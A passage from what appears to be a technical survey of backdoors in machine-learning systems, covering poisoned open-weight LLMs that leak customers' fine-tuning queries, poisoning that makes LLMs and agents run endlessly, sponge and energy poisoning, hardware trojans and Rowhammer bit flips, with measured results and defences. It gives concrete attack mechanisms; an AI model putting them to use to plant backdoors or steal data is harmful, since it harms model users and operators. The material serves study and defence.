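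| Model, private data and conditions | Ordinary starting model | Poisoned starting model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| ClinicalBERT, medical notes | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| The same, only the top five word scores visible | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits after training | 4.5% | 15.0% |
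| The same, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| The same, 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| The same, 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The poisoning was hard to notice, since ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.8% instead of 75.0% and GPT-Neo's loss on ordinary text didn't change. The attack also exposed people who weren't on the attacker's list, identifying about 66% of other records of the same kind. The language-model figures are probably higher than an attacker could expect in practice, because each personal record appeared ten times in GPT-Neo's fine-tuning text.

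### Recovering a customer's prompts from an open-weight language model

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extract the fine-tuning text itself without a list of candidates. The attacker is a company that publishes an open-weight language model. Its customers fine-tune the model on pairs of queries and responses and offer the result as a service. The attacker wants the queries because they may be expensive to collect or contain users' private information, while anyone with a good query can get a decent response from a strong model.

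Before release, the publisher trains the model to obey a secret instruction to repeat a training query that starts with a given word, and to refuse if it has seen no such query. At first, the model can repeat only the publisher's own queries. After a customer fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's queries, which the publisher has never seen.

The method depends on whether the customer calculates the loss, the measure of the model's errors, on the queries as well as the responses. If so, the model gradually memorises the queries. The version of Hugging Face's TRL training library that Zhang and colleagues used included the queries by default. A user of a chat service normally can't easily extract them, because the model answers queries rather than writing them. The backdoor makes the model respond to the secret instruction by writing text as if it were the user,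 so it can reproduce the queries it memorised.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The customers' data consisted of 5,000 examples from either a general collection of instructions or one with added questions about finance. Almost none of the queries in this data appeared in the publisher's own data. An attacker who guessed the opening words from public datasets recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. An attacker who knew all the opening words and how often each occurred recovered 94.9% from the largest model. In a smaller test on one 7-billion-parameter model, the attacker recovered 9% of the queries even without the backdoor and 40% with it. The backdoored models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

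The attack needs a very large number of requests. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 answers for each opening word and tried at least 50 words, for a total of as many as 100,000 requests. The 94.9% figure required 200 answers per training example, or a million in total. Many answers were also partly invented, so the attacker has to pick out the real training queries, for example by looking for text that recurs. Limits on the number of requests would therefore slow the attack considerably, though the paper doesn't test them.

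The researchers tried several defences:

- A customer can ask the model to repeat its training data and see whether it does so suspiciously well. This exposed a backdoor whose secret instruction was in plain English, but not one that used a string of nonsense.
- Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised the queries more thoroughly.
- DP-SGD almost eliminated the leak, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14% to between 1% and 5%, and training took about one and a half times as much memory and time.
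- Additional safety training made one of two models refuse more often, and the attacker got round this by asking more times.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory, but one of their experiments suggests a more promising one. When the customer left the queries out of the loss, the average match between the model's output and real queries fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than for a clean model trained in the usual way. They present including the queries in the loss as a condition of the attack, but the customer controls that setting. They don't report whether leaving the queries out makes the fine-tuned model less useful, and it wouldn't stop the model from memorising the responses.

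### What success depends on

The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) matters most for data traps. Feng and Tramèr tested only SGD, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the changes would probably no longer form a clean copy of the input. The other two attacks rely on ordinary memorisation, so they should be less sensitive to the optimiser.

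The choice of parameters to train matters for a similar reason, because a trap in a weight that LoRA leaves fixed can't record anything. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. LoRA weakened Wen and colleagues' attack but made little difference to Zhang and colleagues', which also survived compression to 8 bits. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) reports that NeuroImprint, a backdoor for federated fine-tuning, works under LoRA too. In tests on BERT, GPT-2 and two newer language models, it recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning samples closely in meaning, a looser standard than Zhang and colleagues' word-for-word match. NeuroImprint also avoids the loss of accuracy that Feng and Tramèr saw, because it adds the same amount to every number in a token's representation and the next normalisation step removes that amount by subtracting the average.

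A long fine-tuning run gives little protection. Once a trap has shut, it keeps the data it captured until the run ends, although the components around traps in a transformer can drift and stop working. Wen and colleagues' attack still worked well after 20,000 steps.

The attacks also require different kinds of access to the finished model. An attacker using data traps in transformers needs the model's parameters, so these traps threaten organisations that publish their fine-tuned models. Wen and colleagues' attacker needs numerical scores, while Zhang and colleagues' needs only text. The attacker must also know which services use the altered model. Developers often name their starting model. To identify it when they don't, Zhang and colleagues added a second trigger that produces a fixed, meaningless reply. This trigger identified fine-tuned copies of two models in 99% and 81% of attempts.

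*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* argues that backdoors in the weights often work only if the private data happens to contain a phrase the attacker chose in advance, and so miss rare random strings such as passwords for online services. This is its reason for attacking through program code instead. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that needs no opening word and recovered about as many queries, but they report no test on random strings.

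Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums (hashes) of the original files and that users insist on them. Checksums would expose an altered copy uploaded under a familiar name, but not the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues describe, because the attacker in that case publishes the original files.

### Whether anyone has done this

The evidence for these attacks comes from laboratories. Feng and Tramèr, Wen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all altered the models themselves and fine-tuned them on research datasets, and none describes a real theft of this kind. The absence of a real case in their work is weak reassurance, because a victim would see no sign that an attacker had downloaded a published model and read its weights in private.

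South Korea's privacy regulator has twice found AI companies training on the sort of data that such a backdoor could capture. In 2021 it found that ScatterLab had trained on private chats containing names, phone numbers and addresses, a finding that *Secret Stealing Attacks* cites. In 2024 it found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

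## Backdoors that make a model slow, costly or unable to finish

ETSI cited no experiment when it said that a backdoor may redirect resources or degrade performance, but researchers have since published several. In most of them, the model keeps working but takes longer, uses more energy or doesn't stop. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks flood a service with requests. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack meant to increase a model's running time or energy use can instead consist of a single request of normal size that causes a lot of computation. Filters that count requests or limit their size often miss such an attack.

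### Why some inputs cost more than others

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. It stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit set by the operator. So the length of an answer, and with it most of the computation, depends on the model's own predictions. A 16,000-token answer takes 32 times as many passes as a 500-token one.

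In some image networks, ReLU sets many internal values to zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so specialised accelerators save energy by skipping those multiplications. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite early research in which 44% of a network's operations on average involved a zero. An accelerator that skipped them used half the energy. Ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip scattered zeros, so an attack on this saving matters mainly for specialised chips.

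Object detectors, which draw boxes around the cars or people in a picture, first propose many overlapping boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares the boxes and discards duplicates. In common versions, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons.

### Crafted inputs and planted effects

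The first attacks of this kind changed a model's input rather than the model itself. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) described inputs that reduce the number of zeros in a network without lowering its accuracy. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs crafted to use as much energy and time as possible. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased energy use and running time about thirtyfold in language models, and raised the response time of a cloud translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was much weaker. A later study found an increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested and couldn't reproduce the original results.

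An attacker who uses sponge examples also has to compute a new one for each request because, as Cinà and colleagues note, a service can recognise and block a user who keeps sending similar inputs. An attacker who alters the training or the weights does the laborious part once, and then needs only ordinary inputs or a simple trigger.

### Sponge poisoning and energy backdoors

Cinà and colleagues call their attack sponge poisoning. It suits an attacker who trains a model on a customer's behalf or takes part in federated learning. Like the malicious code that hides training records in parameters, it adds a term to the loss:

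total loss = prediction error − λ · E

E estimates how many neurons have a non-zero output, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to raising that number. Training can't easily maximise a plain count, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing gradually. The attack replaces it with a smooth estimate in which a neuron with output a contributes:

a² / (a² + σ)

This is 0 when a is 0 and close to 1 when a² is much larger than σ. With a small σ, even a weakly active neuron gives a value close to 1, so the network can learn to keep many neurons slightly active. This prevents the skipping but barely affects the answers.

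The attacker needs to control only part of the training. Gu and colleagues report that, on a simulated accelerator, controlling 5–15% of the updates raised energy use by up to 57% and kept accuracy within three percentage points. Sponge poisoning raises energy use on every input, so it has no trigger and isn't strictly a backdoor. An owner could notice it by comparing the model's energy use with a clean model's, but few owners who outsource training have a clean model. If the owner sets an energy limit, the attacker can tune the attack to stay below it.

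Phones are a more natural target than data centres because they run on batteries and slow down when they overheat. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested the attack on phone processors with two small image networks. They concluded that newer processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones without them. One such accelerator ran at 2.1 trillion operations per second on a network with no zero weights and at 6.9 trillion when three quarters of the weights were zero. An attacker who removes zeros can therefore slow such a chip more than one that gains less speed from them.

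Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, added a trigger, a faint pattern laid over the image. The attacker first trains the network to put triggered images in an extra class of their own, which teaches it to tell them apart from clean ones. The attacker then removes that class and fine-tunes the network to label triggered images correctly. In both phases, the loss rewards activity on triggered images and penalises it on clean ones.

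The trigger raised energy use by only 1.1% to 1.4% across the four combinations of network and dataset. The researchers expressed energy as a share of what the accelerator would use if it skipped nothing. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, that share was 86.3% on clean images and 87.3% on triggered ones, compared with 86.6% for an untouched model. Even an attack that stopped the accelerator from skipping anything could have raised energy use by only 14% to 22%. In one combination, accuracy on triggered images was also 12 points below that of the untouched model. The experiment shows that a trigger can control energy use, but a 1% increase wouldn't noticeably shorten a battery's life.

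### Backdoors in object detectors

Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor, planted by poisoning the training, that makes a detector spend longer on non-maximum suppression (NMS) when an image contains the trigger, without changing its accuracy on clean images. They don't report the length of the delay. Most measurements of NMS attacks come from crafted images. An independent re-evaluation of four such attacks, across 15 versions of the YOLO detector and seven hardware platforms, produced results that were largely discouraging for attackers.

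One of its objections is weaker against a backdoor. Crafted images failed when the attacker had prepared them for a different version or size of detector, but someone who plants a backdoor has the exact model. The other objection applies to both crafted images and backdoors. A detector can pass at most 25,000 boxes to NMS in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8, and someone who alters only the weights can't raise that limit. Even at those limits, NMS on a GPU would finish within the 100 to 500 milliseconds that the evaluators took as a typical time budget. On a general-purpose processor, YOLOv5 could take up to two seconds.

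Some newer detectors do not use NMS, which removes this weakness, but the delay can reappear in the next component. A tracker that follows objects from frame to frame has to match every new detection against the objects it is already tracking, so many false detections slow it down.

### Language models that don't stop

Language models give an attacker much more room to lengthen the computation. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, first asked seven models in plain English for very long outputs, such as a word repeated thousands of times or an enormous article. The models refused or stopped early, and their outputs averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write answers longer than those in their fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on longer and longer repetitive answers, its answers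 to repetition requests grew accordingly.

The attack uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepts as few as ten examples. Nine of the ten were normal, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something with an answer as long as the model could produce. The fine-tuning cost less than $1. On 100 new repetition requests, GPT-4o then always ran to its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with an average of 489 after fine-tuning on ten clean examples. GPT-4o mini went from 584 tokens to the same limit. Both models repeated the right word but ignored how many times the user had asked for it. The quality and length of their ordinary answers hardly changed.

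Only repetition requests set off the long outputs, and requests to count or to write long articles got answers of the usual length. The attacker ran the fine-tuning job and fabricated a tenth of the data. Gao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with a much smaller share, such as one example slipped into another company's set of thousands.

An attacker who publishes a model has more control and can use a proper trigger, a short phrase added to any request. Gao and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and put the trigger in 1% of the training examples. They compared two methods:

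- In the first, the triggered examples have answers that follow an endless pattern, such as counting, and lack the end-of-sequence token. Triggered outputs averaged roughly 3,000 to 9,700 tokens.
- In the second, an extra term in the loss lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position. Outputs averaged between 13,700 tokens and the 16,384-token limit.

Without the trigger, models trained by the second method gave answers of nearly normal length, and their quality scores fell by at most 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Only one model was tested with fewer poisoned examples. When trained by the second method, it still reached the limit with the trigger in only 0.1% of the data.

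Gu and colleagues add that this backdoor survives later safety training, which would make it much harder to remove. The experiments that Gao and colleagues describe don't test this, so the claim needs other evidence.

### Agents caught in loops

An agent, a language model that can use tools, can get stuck without writing much text. Gao and colleagues trained three kinds of agent to get stuck when a trigger appeared. A programming agent wrote and ran a program containing an infinite loop. An agent operating a computer issued a command that made the machine wait for more than a day. A shopping agent kept trying to buy a planted product whose purchase button didn't work.

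These backdoors succeeded in 90% to 100% of triggered tasks, and performance on other tasks stayed about the same. The researchers put the trigger in 1% of the programming agent's training examples and in 20% of the other two agents' examples. A developer who reads samples of the data might well notice a share of 20%, but smaller shares also worked. With 5%, the computer-operating agent still got stuck in 80% of triggered tasks and the shopping agent in 75%. With 0.1%, the programming agent wrote the infinite loop in 98% of triggered tasks on one test and 23% on another. The agents used models that were small even in 2024, but the principle doesn't depend on size, since a single bad command is enough to block a tool.

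### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Gu and colleagues consider them a larger target because the amount of reasoning varies so much between questions. In one attack they describe, prompts led reasoning models to produce 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as normal questions did. In another, the attacker places decoy puzzles in public text that the model reads while answering. The model produces up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still answers correctly, so checking the quality of its answers doesn't reveal the attack.

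The survey's attacks on reasoning models work through prompts or text the model reads, so they show how long such a model can run but not how well a planted trigger would work. An attacker could presumably train a model to delay the end of its reasoning, as Gao and colleagues delayed the end of a model's answer. The closest planted backdoor in the survey makes a vision-language model for driving give abnormally long responses when certain reflections appear in the camera image. Gao and colleagues attacked proprietary models from July and August 2024, and their results don't establish whether the same ten examples would work on later models.

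### What a few long answers do to a shared server

Suppose a normal answer has 500 tokens and a triggered one has 16,000. If a share f of requests carries the trigger, the mean output is:

500(1 − f) + 16,000f

Average output per request is 655 tokens when 1% of requests carry the trigger and 1,275 tokens when 5% do. For an operator who pays for computing by the token, output costs would rise by 31% and 155%, respectively.

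Whether other users notice depends on how busy the server already is. Suppose a server can generate 10,000 tokens a second and receives 15 requests a second, and normal traffic uses 7,500 tokens a second, or 75% of capacity. The table shows how the load changes with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer and with a limit of 2,000, assuming that no normal answer exceeds 2,000 tokens.

| Requests with the trigger | Mean output, 16,000 limit | Load | Mean output, 2,000 limit | Load |
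|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 75% | 500 | 75% |
| 1% | 655 | 98% | 515 | 77% |
| 5% | 1,275 | 191% | 575 | 86% |

With the higher limit, the server reaches full capacity when about 1.1% of requests carry the trigger. Beyond that point, requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, and the queue grows until users give up or the operator rejects some requests. A server that normally runs at half its capacity could handle about 3.2% of requests carrying the trigger, and one that normally runs at 30% could handle about 7.5%.

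Delays become serious before the server is full. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 0.075 seconds under normal traffic and about 12 seconds when 1% of requests trigger the backdoor. The wait grows partly because the load is higher and partly because normal requests get stuck behind very long ones. Real servers process many requests together, so their exact waits will differ, but they also slow down sharply near capacity. In one simulation that Gu and colleagues report, an attack roughly doubled the demand on a shared cloud model, and the slowest 1% of normal requests took at least 2 to 13 times as long, depending on how requests arrived.

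The attacker doesn't need much traffic for this, since one percent of 15 requests a second is only about nine a minute. If the trigger is a common phrase, legitimate users will set it off, and the attacker doesn't need to send anything.

### From laboratory figures to an outage

Gao and colleagues measured output length but not delays for other users. Their warning that such attacks could make robots or self-driving cars fail is plausible, but they didn't test it. The size of their main result also depends on the output limit. Outputs grew from about 500 tokens to the limit of 16,384, a factor of roughly 30. With a limit of 4,096, the factor would have been about 8.

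A large slowdown in one component can slow the whole system much less. If a component normally takes a share s of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes 1 + s(A − 1) times slower, provided the steps run one after another. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a driving system that slowed object tracking by a factor of 454 on average but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. In a phone app that uses an image network, the affected step might take only a small share of the total time. In a chatbot, generating tokens takes up most of the time, so slowing it slows the whole system by nearly as much.

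Long answers may not be the most efficient way to overload a modern language-model server, which processes requests together and adds new ones as others finish. According to the survey, one group of researchers found that in their setup, long outputs alone did less damage than attacks on the server's scheduling and its memory for ongoing conversations. An operator with spare capacity and sensible limits could probably withstand the attack in the worked example. The risk is greater for a small company that runs a downloaded model on one or two busy machines with the default settings.

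### What limits the damage, and who else pays

A cap on output length is the most direct remedy for a model that doesn't stop. The serving software enforces it, so it works whether the attacker used a prompt, a backdoor or flipped bits in the weights. Asking the model to be brief is less reliable because a backdoor can override the request. In the example, lowering the cap from 16,000 to 2,000 tokens keeps the server below capacity even when 5% of requests carry the trigger. However, a lower cap would also cut off reports and programs for people with a legitimate need for long answers. The cap is harder to set for reasoning models, which can need many thousands of tokens to answer a difficult question. Providers have also been raising their caps. Gao and colleagues note that the maximum rose from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16,384 for GPT-4o, and they ask providers to weigh the added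 risk when they raise it.

An object detector can limit the number of boxes that enter NMS, which reduces the work NMS has to do, or the number that leave it, which protects only the components that come afterwards. The maximum-detections setting in a widely used version of YOLO is the second kind of limit. If the operator sets either limit too low, the detector can miss real people or cars in a crowded street.

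A cap on output length does little to stop an agent from telling its machine to wait for a day, because the command is only a few tokens long. The operator needs a time limit on each tool call and a limit on repeated actions. These limits also stop legitimate slow jobs, such as long software tests or large downloads. Time limits on the model's own answers may cut off normal users first when the server is busy, because every request then takes longer.

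Per-user quotas work best when they count tokens instead of requests. A quota of 100,000 output tokens an hour allows 200 normal answers but only six of 16,000 tokens. An attacker who wanted to trigger 1% of the traffic in the example would need about 90 accounts. Heavy legitimate users would also hit the quota, and it wouldn't help much when many ordinary users set off the trigger by accident. A shared limit for all unverified users deals with attackers who open many accounts. In one test reported by Gu and colleagues, it cut the delay for the slowest 1% of normal requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it raised the share of legitimate requests from unverified users that the system rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

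Anomaly detection interferes least with normal users if it is accurate. A monitor should easily detect a model that repeats one word thousands of times, and could stop it long before it reaches the cap. Long text that looks sensible is much harder to judge, because hard questions also produce long answers. The prompts that drew almost 19,000 tokens from reasoning models got past the tested detectors more than 98% of the time. Those detectors checked for malicious prompts and outputs, and a backdoor trigger can be an even more ordinary phrase than those prompts.

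Removing the planted behaviour would avoid these trade-offs. Cinà and colleagues reversed sponge poisoning by retraining the model to use less energy, but judged that this took too many resources for most users. Pruning takes fewer. Gu and colleagues cite a study of small sensing devices in which it reduced the energy use of poisoned models from about 4 times the normal level to about 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy.

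## Backdoors in the chip rather than the model

Training data, program code and parameter files can all carry a backdoor, but their owner can copy, hash and examine them. A hardware trojan is in the circuit that runs the model, so the chip can produce a different output from the one the parameters should give, even if the model is clean and its hash is correct.

### How a trojan gets into a chip

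A chip's designer describes the circuit in a specialised language, licenses ready-made blocks from other firms, uses commercial software to turn the description into a network of logic gates, and sends the result to a foundry for manufacture. ETSI warned about the design tools and foundries. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) also lists the designer, the supplier of a licensed block and anyone who intercepts the design files as possible attackers. A single malicious party is often enough to plant a backdoor. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) points out that a government could press a foundry or designer to alter products meant for export.

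A hardware trojan's trigger is a small circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a certain input, an unusual internal value or the millionth computation. ETSI also mentions trojans that activate when the silicon wears out. The payload is the circuit that then does the damage, for instance by replacing one number with another.

Manufacturers usually finish an AI accelerator before the model exists, and customers load many different models onto it. A trojan meant to make one model misread stop signs therefore needs a way to identify which model is running and which numbers to change. The experiments below solve this problem in different ways.

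### Four ways to change a model's answers

Each of these four experiments makes a model give a wrong answer, which harms integrity. None of them leaks training data or stops the service.

Clements and Lao avoided the difficulty by assuming a chip with one trained network wired permanently into it. Their attacker is in the supply chain and knows the network's structure and weights but not its data. The attacker chooses one image as the trigger and computes the internal values the network produces for that image. An algorithm then looks for a small set of neurons in one layer whose outputs must change to produce a wrong answer. When the trojan detects the trigger's internal values, it alters the outputs of those neurons.

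On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two out of 5,880, was enough to cause a wrong answer. Forcing a chosen digit took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. The abstract gives the 0.03% figure for forcing a chosen answer, but according to the results it applies to any wrong answer. The altered networks still gave the same answers as the originals on all the other test images. Clements and Lao simulated the attacks in software without building a circuit, so their percentages count neurons and give little indication of the size of a real trojan. They expected existing detection methods to miss such small changes but didn't test any.

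Warnecke and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial accelerator, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, which they ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the owner can reconfigure. The attacker doesn't need to know the model in advance. The trojan stays inactive until the attacker obtains the model from a deployed device, computes a backdoor for it and loads the result into the trojan.

The trojan sits where the accelerator fetches parameters from memory. It checks the address of each fetch against a stored list and, when one matches, replaces the incoming parameters with the attacker's. The copy in memory stays intact, so hashing it doesn't reveal the substitution. Attestation wouldn't help either, because it identifies software, not circuits. A trojan could even sit in the TEE's root of trust, the hardware on which its guarantees depend.

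Space inside an accelerator is scarce, so the team penalised each parameter change during training to keep the number of changes small. They targeted a network that recognises traffic signs and used a patch covering 6.25% of the image as the trigger. Before the team converted the model to 8-bit numbers for the accelerator, changing seven parameters gave the backdoor a 90% success rate. The conversion weakened the backdoor. On the device, 30 changes made it work on 78.15% of triggered images, and further changes raised this to 83% at most. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean 8-bit model.

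The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no delay. Its main weakness is that the attacker has to compromise first the supply chain and then the deployed device, for example in a car workshop or through a remote update. Warnecke and colleagues consider this within reach of states and large corporations. They loaded the backdoor by reconfiguring the FPGA. A fixed chip can't be reconfigured this way, so a trojan in one would need a separate loading mechanism, which they didn't build.

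*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly alters the model so that one to three neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. By itself, the model still classifies the image correctly. A circuit on the chip monitors the top bits of those values and, when they are high enough, raises the score of the class the attacker wants. The attack suits a hardware company that prepares a customer's model for a custom chip, because the company handles both the model and the chip.

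The team tested four sets of images, with a 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of triggered images when the trojan was active and on at most 0.6% when it wasn't. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. Programs that scan models for backdoors found nothing. One of them, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small pattern that changes the model's answer, which this model doesn't have. Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either, probably because the model already gave the right answers to triggered images, so training had nothing to correct.

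The circuit that monitors three neurons occupies about 100 square micrometres in any accelerator and uses 0.024 milliwatts, so its relative overhead depends on the accelerator's own area and power use.

| Accelerator built for | Area without trojan (µm²) | Added area | Power without trojan (mW) | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.10% | 0.70 | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.06% | 51.60 | 0.05% |
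| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | under 0.01% | 186.70 | 0.01% |

These figures come from design software because the team didn't have a chip made. Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable, but they tested only defences that examine the model or its answers. They argue that hardware tests would miss it because the added area and power fall within the normal variation between chips. This is convincing for the ResNet-18 design but less so for an increase of 3.39%. They also left commercial GPUs out of scope and concede that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind in AI accelerators.

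The last of the four attacks, from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), needs no malicious chip. It exploits very slight differences in the results that different GPUs give for the same calculation. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and each type of GPU groups the additions in its own way. In one example, a calculation whose exact result is 1 came out as 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

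Such differences rarely change a model's answer, because the model usually scores one class far above the others. The attacker retrains the model so that the top two classes almost tie for one chosen image. The attacker then tries many variants of the model, reordering some of its internal calculations and flipping a few bits in its parameters, until one variant gives different answers for that image on two kinds of GPU. The image then gets the right label on the developer's test machine and the wrong one on the production server.

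The team tried this on five Nvidia platforms and three image models, with 100 attempts for each pair of platforms. In 32-bit arithmetic, success rates were about 94% or higher, except for one model on the pairing of an A100 with a virtualised A100, which gave identical results and so left no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An attacker could also single out one platform from the rest, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

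This backdoor is fragile and affects only images the attacker chose in advance. It worked less often as the number of chosen images grew, and was ineffective beyond four. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data left between 0% and 6% of the backdoors working. Running the model at mixed precision left 10% to 25% working, and changing the number of images processed together sometimes removed the backdoor. For a buyer who suspects a downloaded model, brief fine-tuning is the easiest remedy. Testing on the same type of GPU as in production would also help, but only if the tests happened to include a chosen image.

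### Trojans that leak data or disable an accelerator

There is less measured evidence for the other two harms. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that trojans in GPUs or other accelerators could extract information, but they cite an earlier survey rather than measurements of their own. They also describe Hermes, an attack that recovered entire models from the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its GPU. Hermes requires physical access to the machine but does not require a trojan.

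*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement. The target is a small device with an accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter on the same chip. The trojan reads the model's parameters from memory and hides them in the device's normal transmissions. Each Wi-Fi frame begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The trojan very slightly weakens some frequencies in that pattern to encode 1s and leaves others unchanged to encode 0s. Eight frequencies carry one byte per frame. The legitimate receiver still synchronises normally, while an attacker within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors, collects the bytes.

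The number of frames needed is:

frames = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) / (8 × bytes per frame)

Extracting a model with five million 8-bit parameters takes five million frames, or about 83 minutes at 1,000 frames a second. A billion-parameter model would take more than 11 days at the same rate, so the method suits small models on phones and sensors better than large language models. Radio noise corrupts some bits. Neural networks tolerate a few wrong bits, and when there are too many, the attacker collects the parameters several times and takes a majority vote on each bit. The team reports that it could reliably extract the largest of its four models within two hours over a stable, fast connection.

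The trojan increased the transmitter's logic by about 1%. Two real radio boards sent and received the data, which is strong evidence that the radio channel works. The evidence for the complete attack is weaker. The board had no room for an accelerator, so the team supplied the parameters from outside, and the connection from the accelerator's memory to the transmitter has been designed but not built. The prototype trojan also leaked all the time instead of waiting for a trigger.

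The trojan leaked the model but not its training data. However, a trojan like this one could give an attacker the white-box access that several of the attacks on training data need, even when the owner never publishes the model. It could in principle also read private data passing through an accelerator during fine-tuning. Barbaza and colleagues did not test either possibility.

The closest experiments to disabling an accelerator leave it running but make its output useless. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), by Raptis and colleagues, describes an attack on networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The trojan runs on an FPGA and, when triggered by a certain input, makes one neuron fire constantly. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, and the network gave the same answer to every input. Before it was triggered, the trojan used an extra milliwatt,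 or 0.028% of the total power.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes trojans triggered by the number of inferences run rather than by the input. After a preset number, one version permanently forces every prediction into the same class. On a test with ten equally common classes, this reduces accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. Other versions swap two classes, or activate only once every set number of inferences, which an operator could easily mistake for an occasional fault.

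These trojans harm availability only in ETSI's broader sense of the term. None of them delays an answer, as the slow-down backdoors in models do, or switches the chip off. Halting a circuit should take less logic than steering it to a particular wrong answer, so experiments with halting are probably missing because researchers find them less interesting, not because they are difficult.

### Bit flips in sound memory

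An attacker can also corrupt a model on a chip that wasn't tampered with at the factory. Computer memory stores bits as electrical charges, and repeatedly reading the same rows can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the victim's model but doesn't need permission to write to the model.

In 2023 Warnecke and colleagues considered Rowhammer too unreliable to compete with a trojan. They cited research in which a single bit flip could take days, and other research in which attacking a model stored in low-precision numbers required several flips. Work published in 2025 weakened the second objection for models stored at full precision.

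The reason is that a 32-bit floating-point number has a group of bits, the exponent, that sets its scale. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of 0.75 turns it into 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which makes every other number in the calculation negligible. In an 8-bit whole number, flipping one bit changes the value by at most 128.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that uses a small change of this kind to plant a backdoor. The attack enlarges one weight in a classifier's last layer, and the attacker then computes a trigger pattern that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight. The paper reports an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06% on clean inputs. The attacker needs white-box access to choose the weight, and the weight must be stored in memory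 where the required bit can be flipped.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced eight bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, and showed that one flip in an exponent could cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The model still returns answers, but almost all of them are wrong. The attacker shares the GPU with the victim, as customers of a cloud service might.

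Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so it can repair a single flipped bit, corrects the flips that GPUHammer produced. On the GPU used in that attack, it slowed some AI workloads by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory, so owners may have left it off. A cloud provider can also refuse to let different customers share a GPU, but this leaves some capacity idle.

### The dispute over a remote off switch

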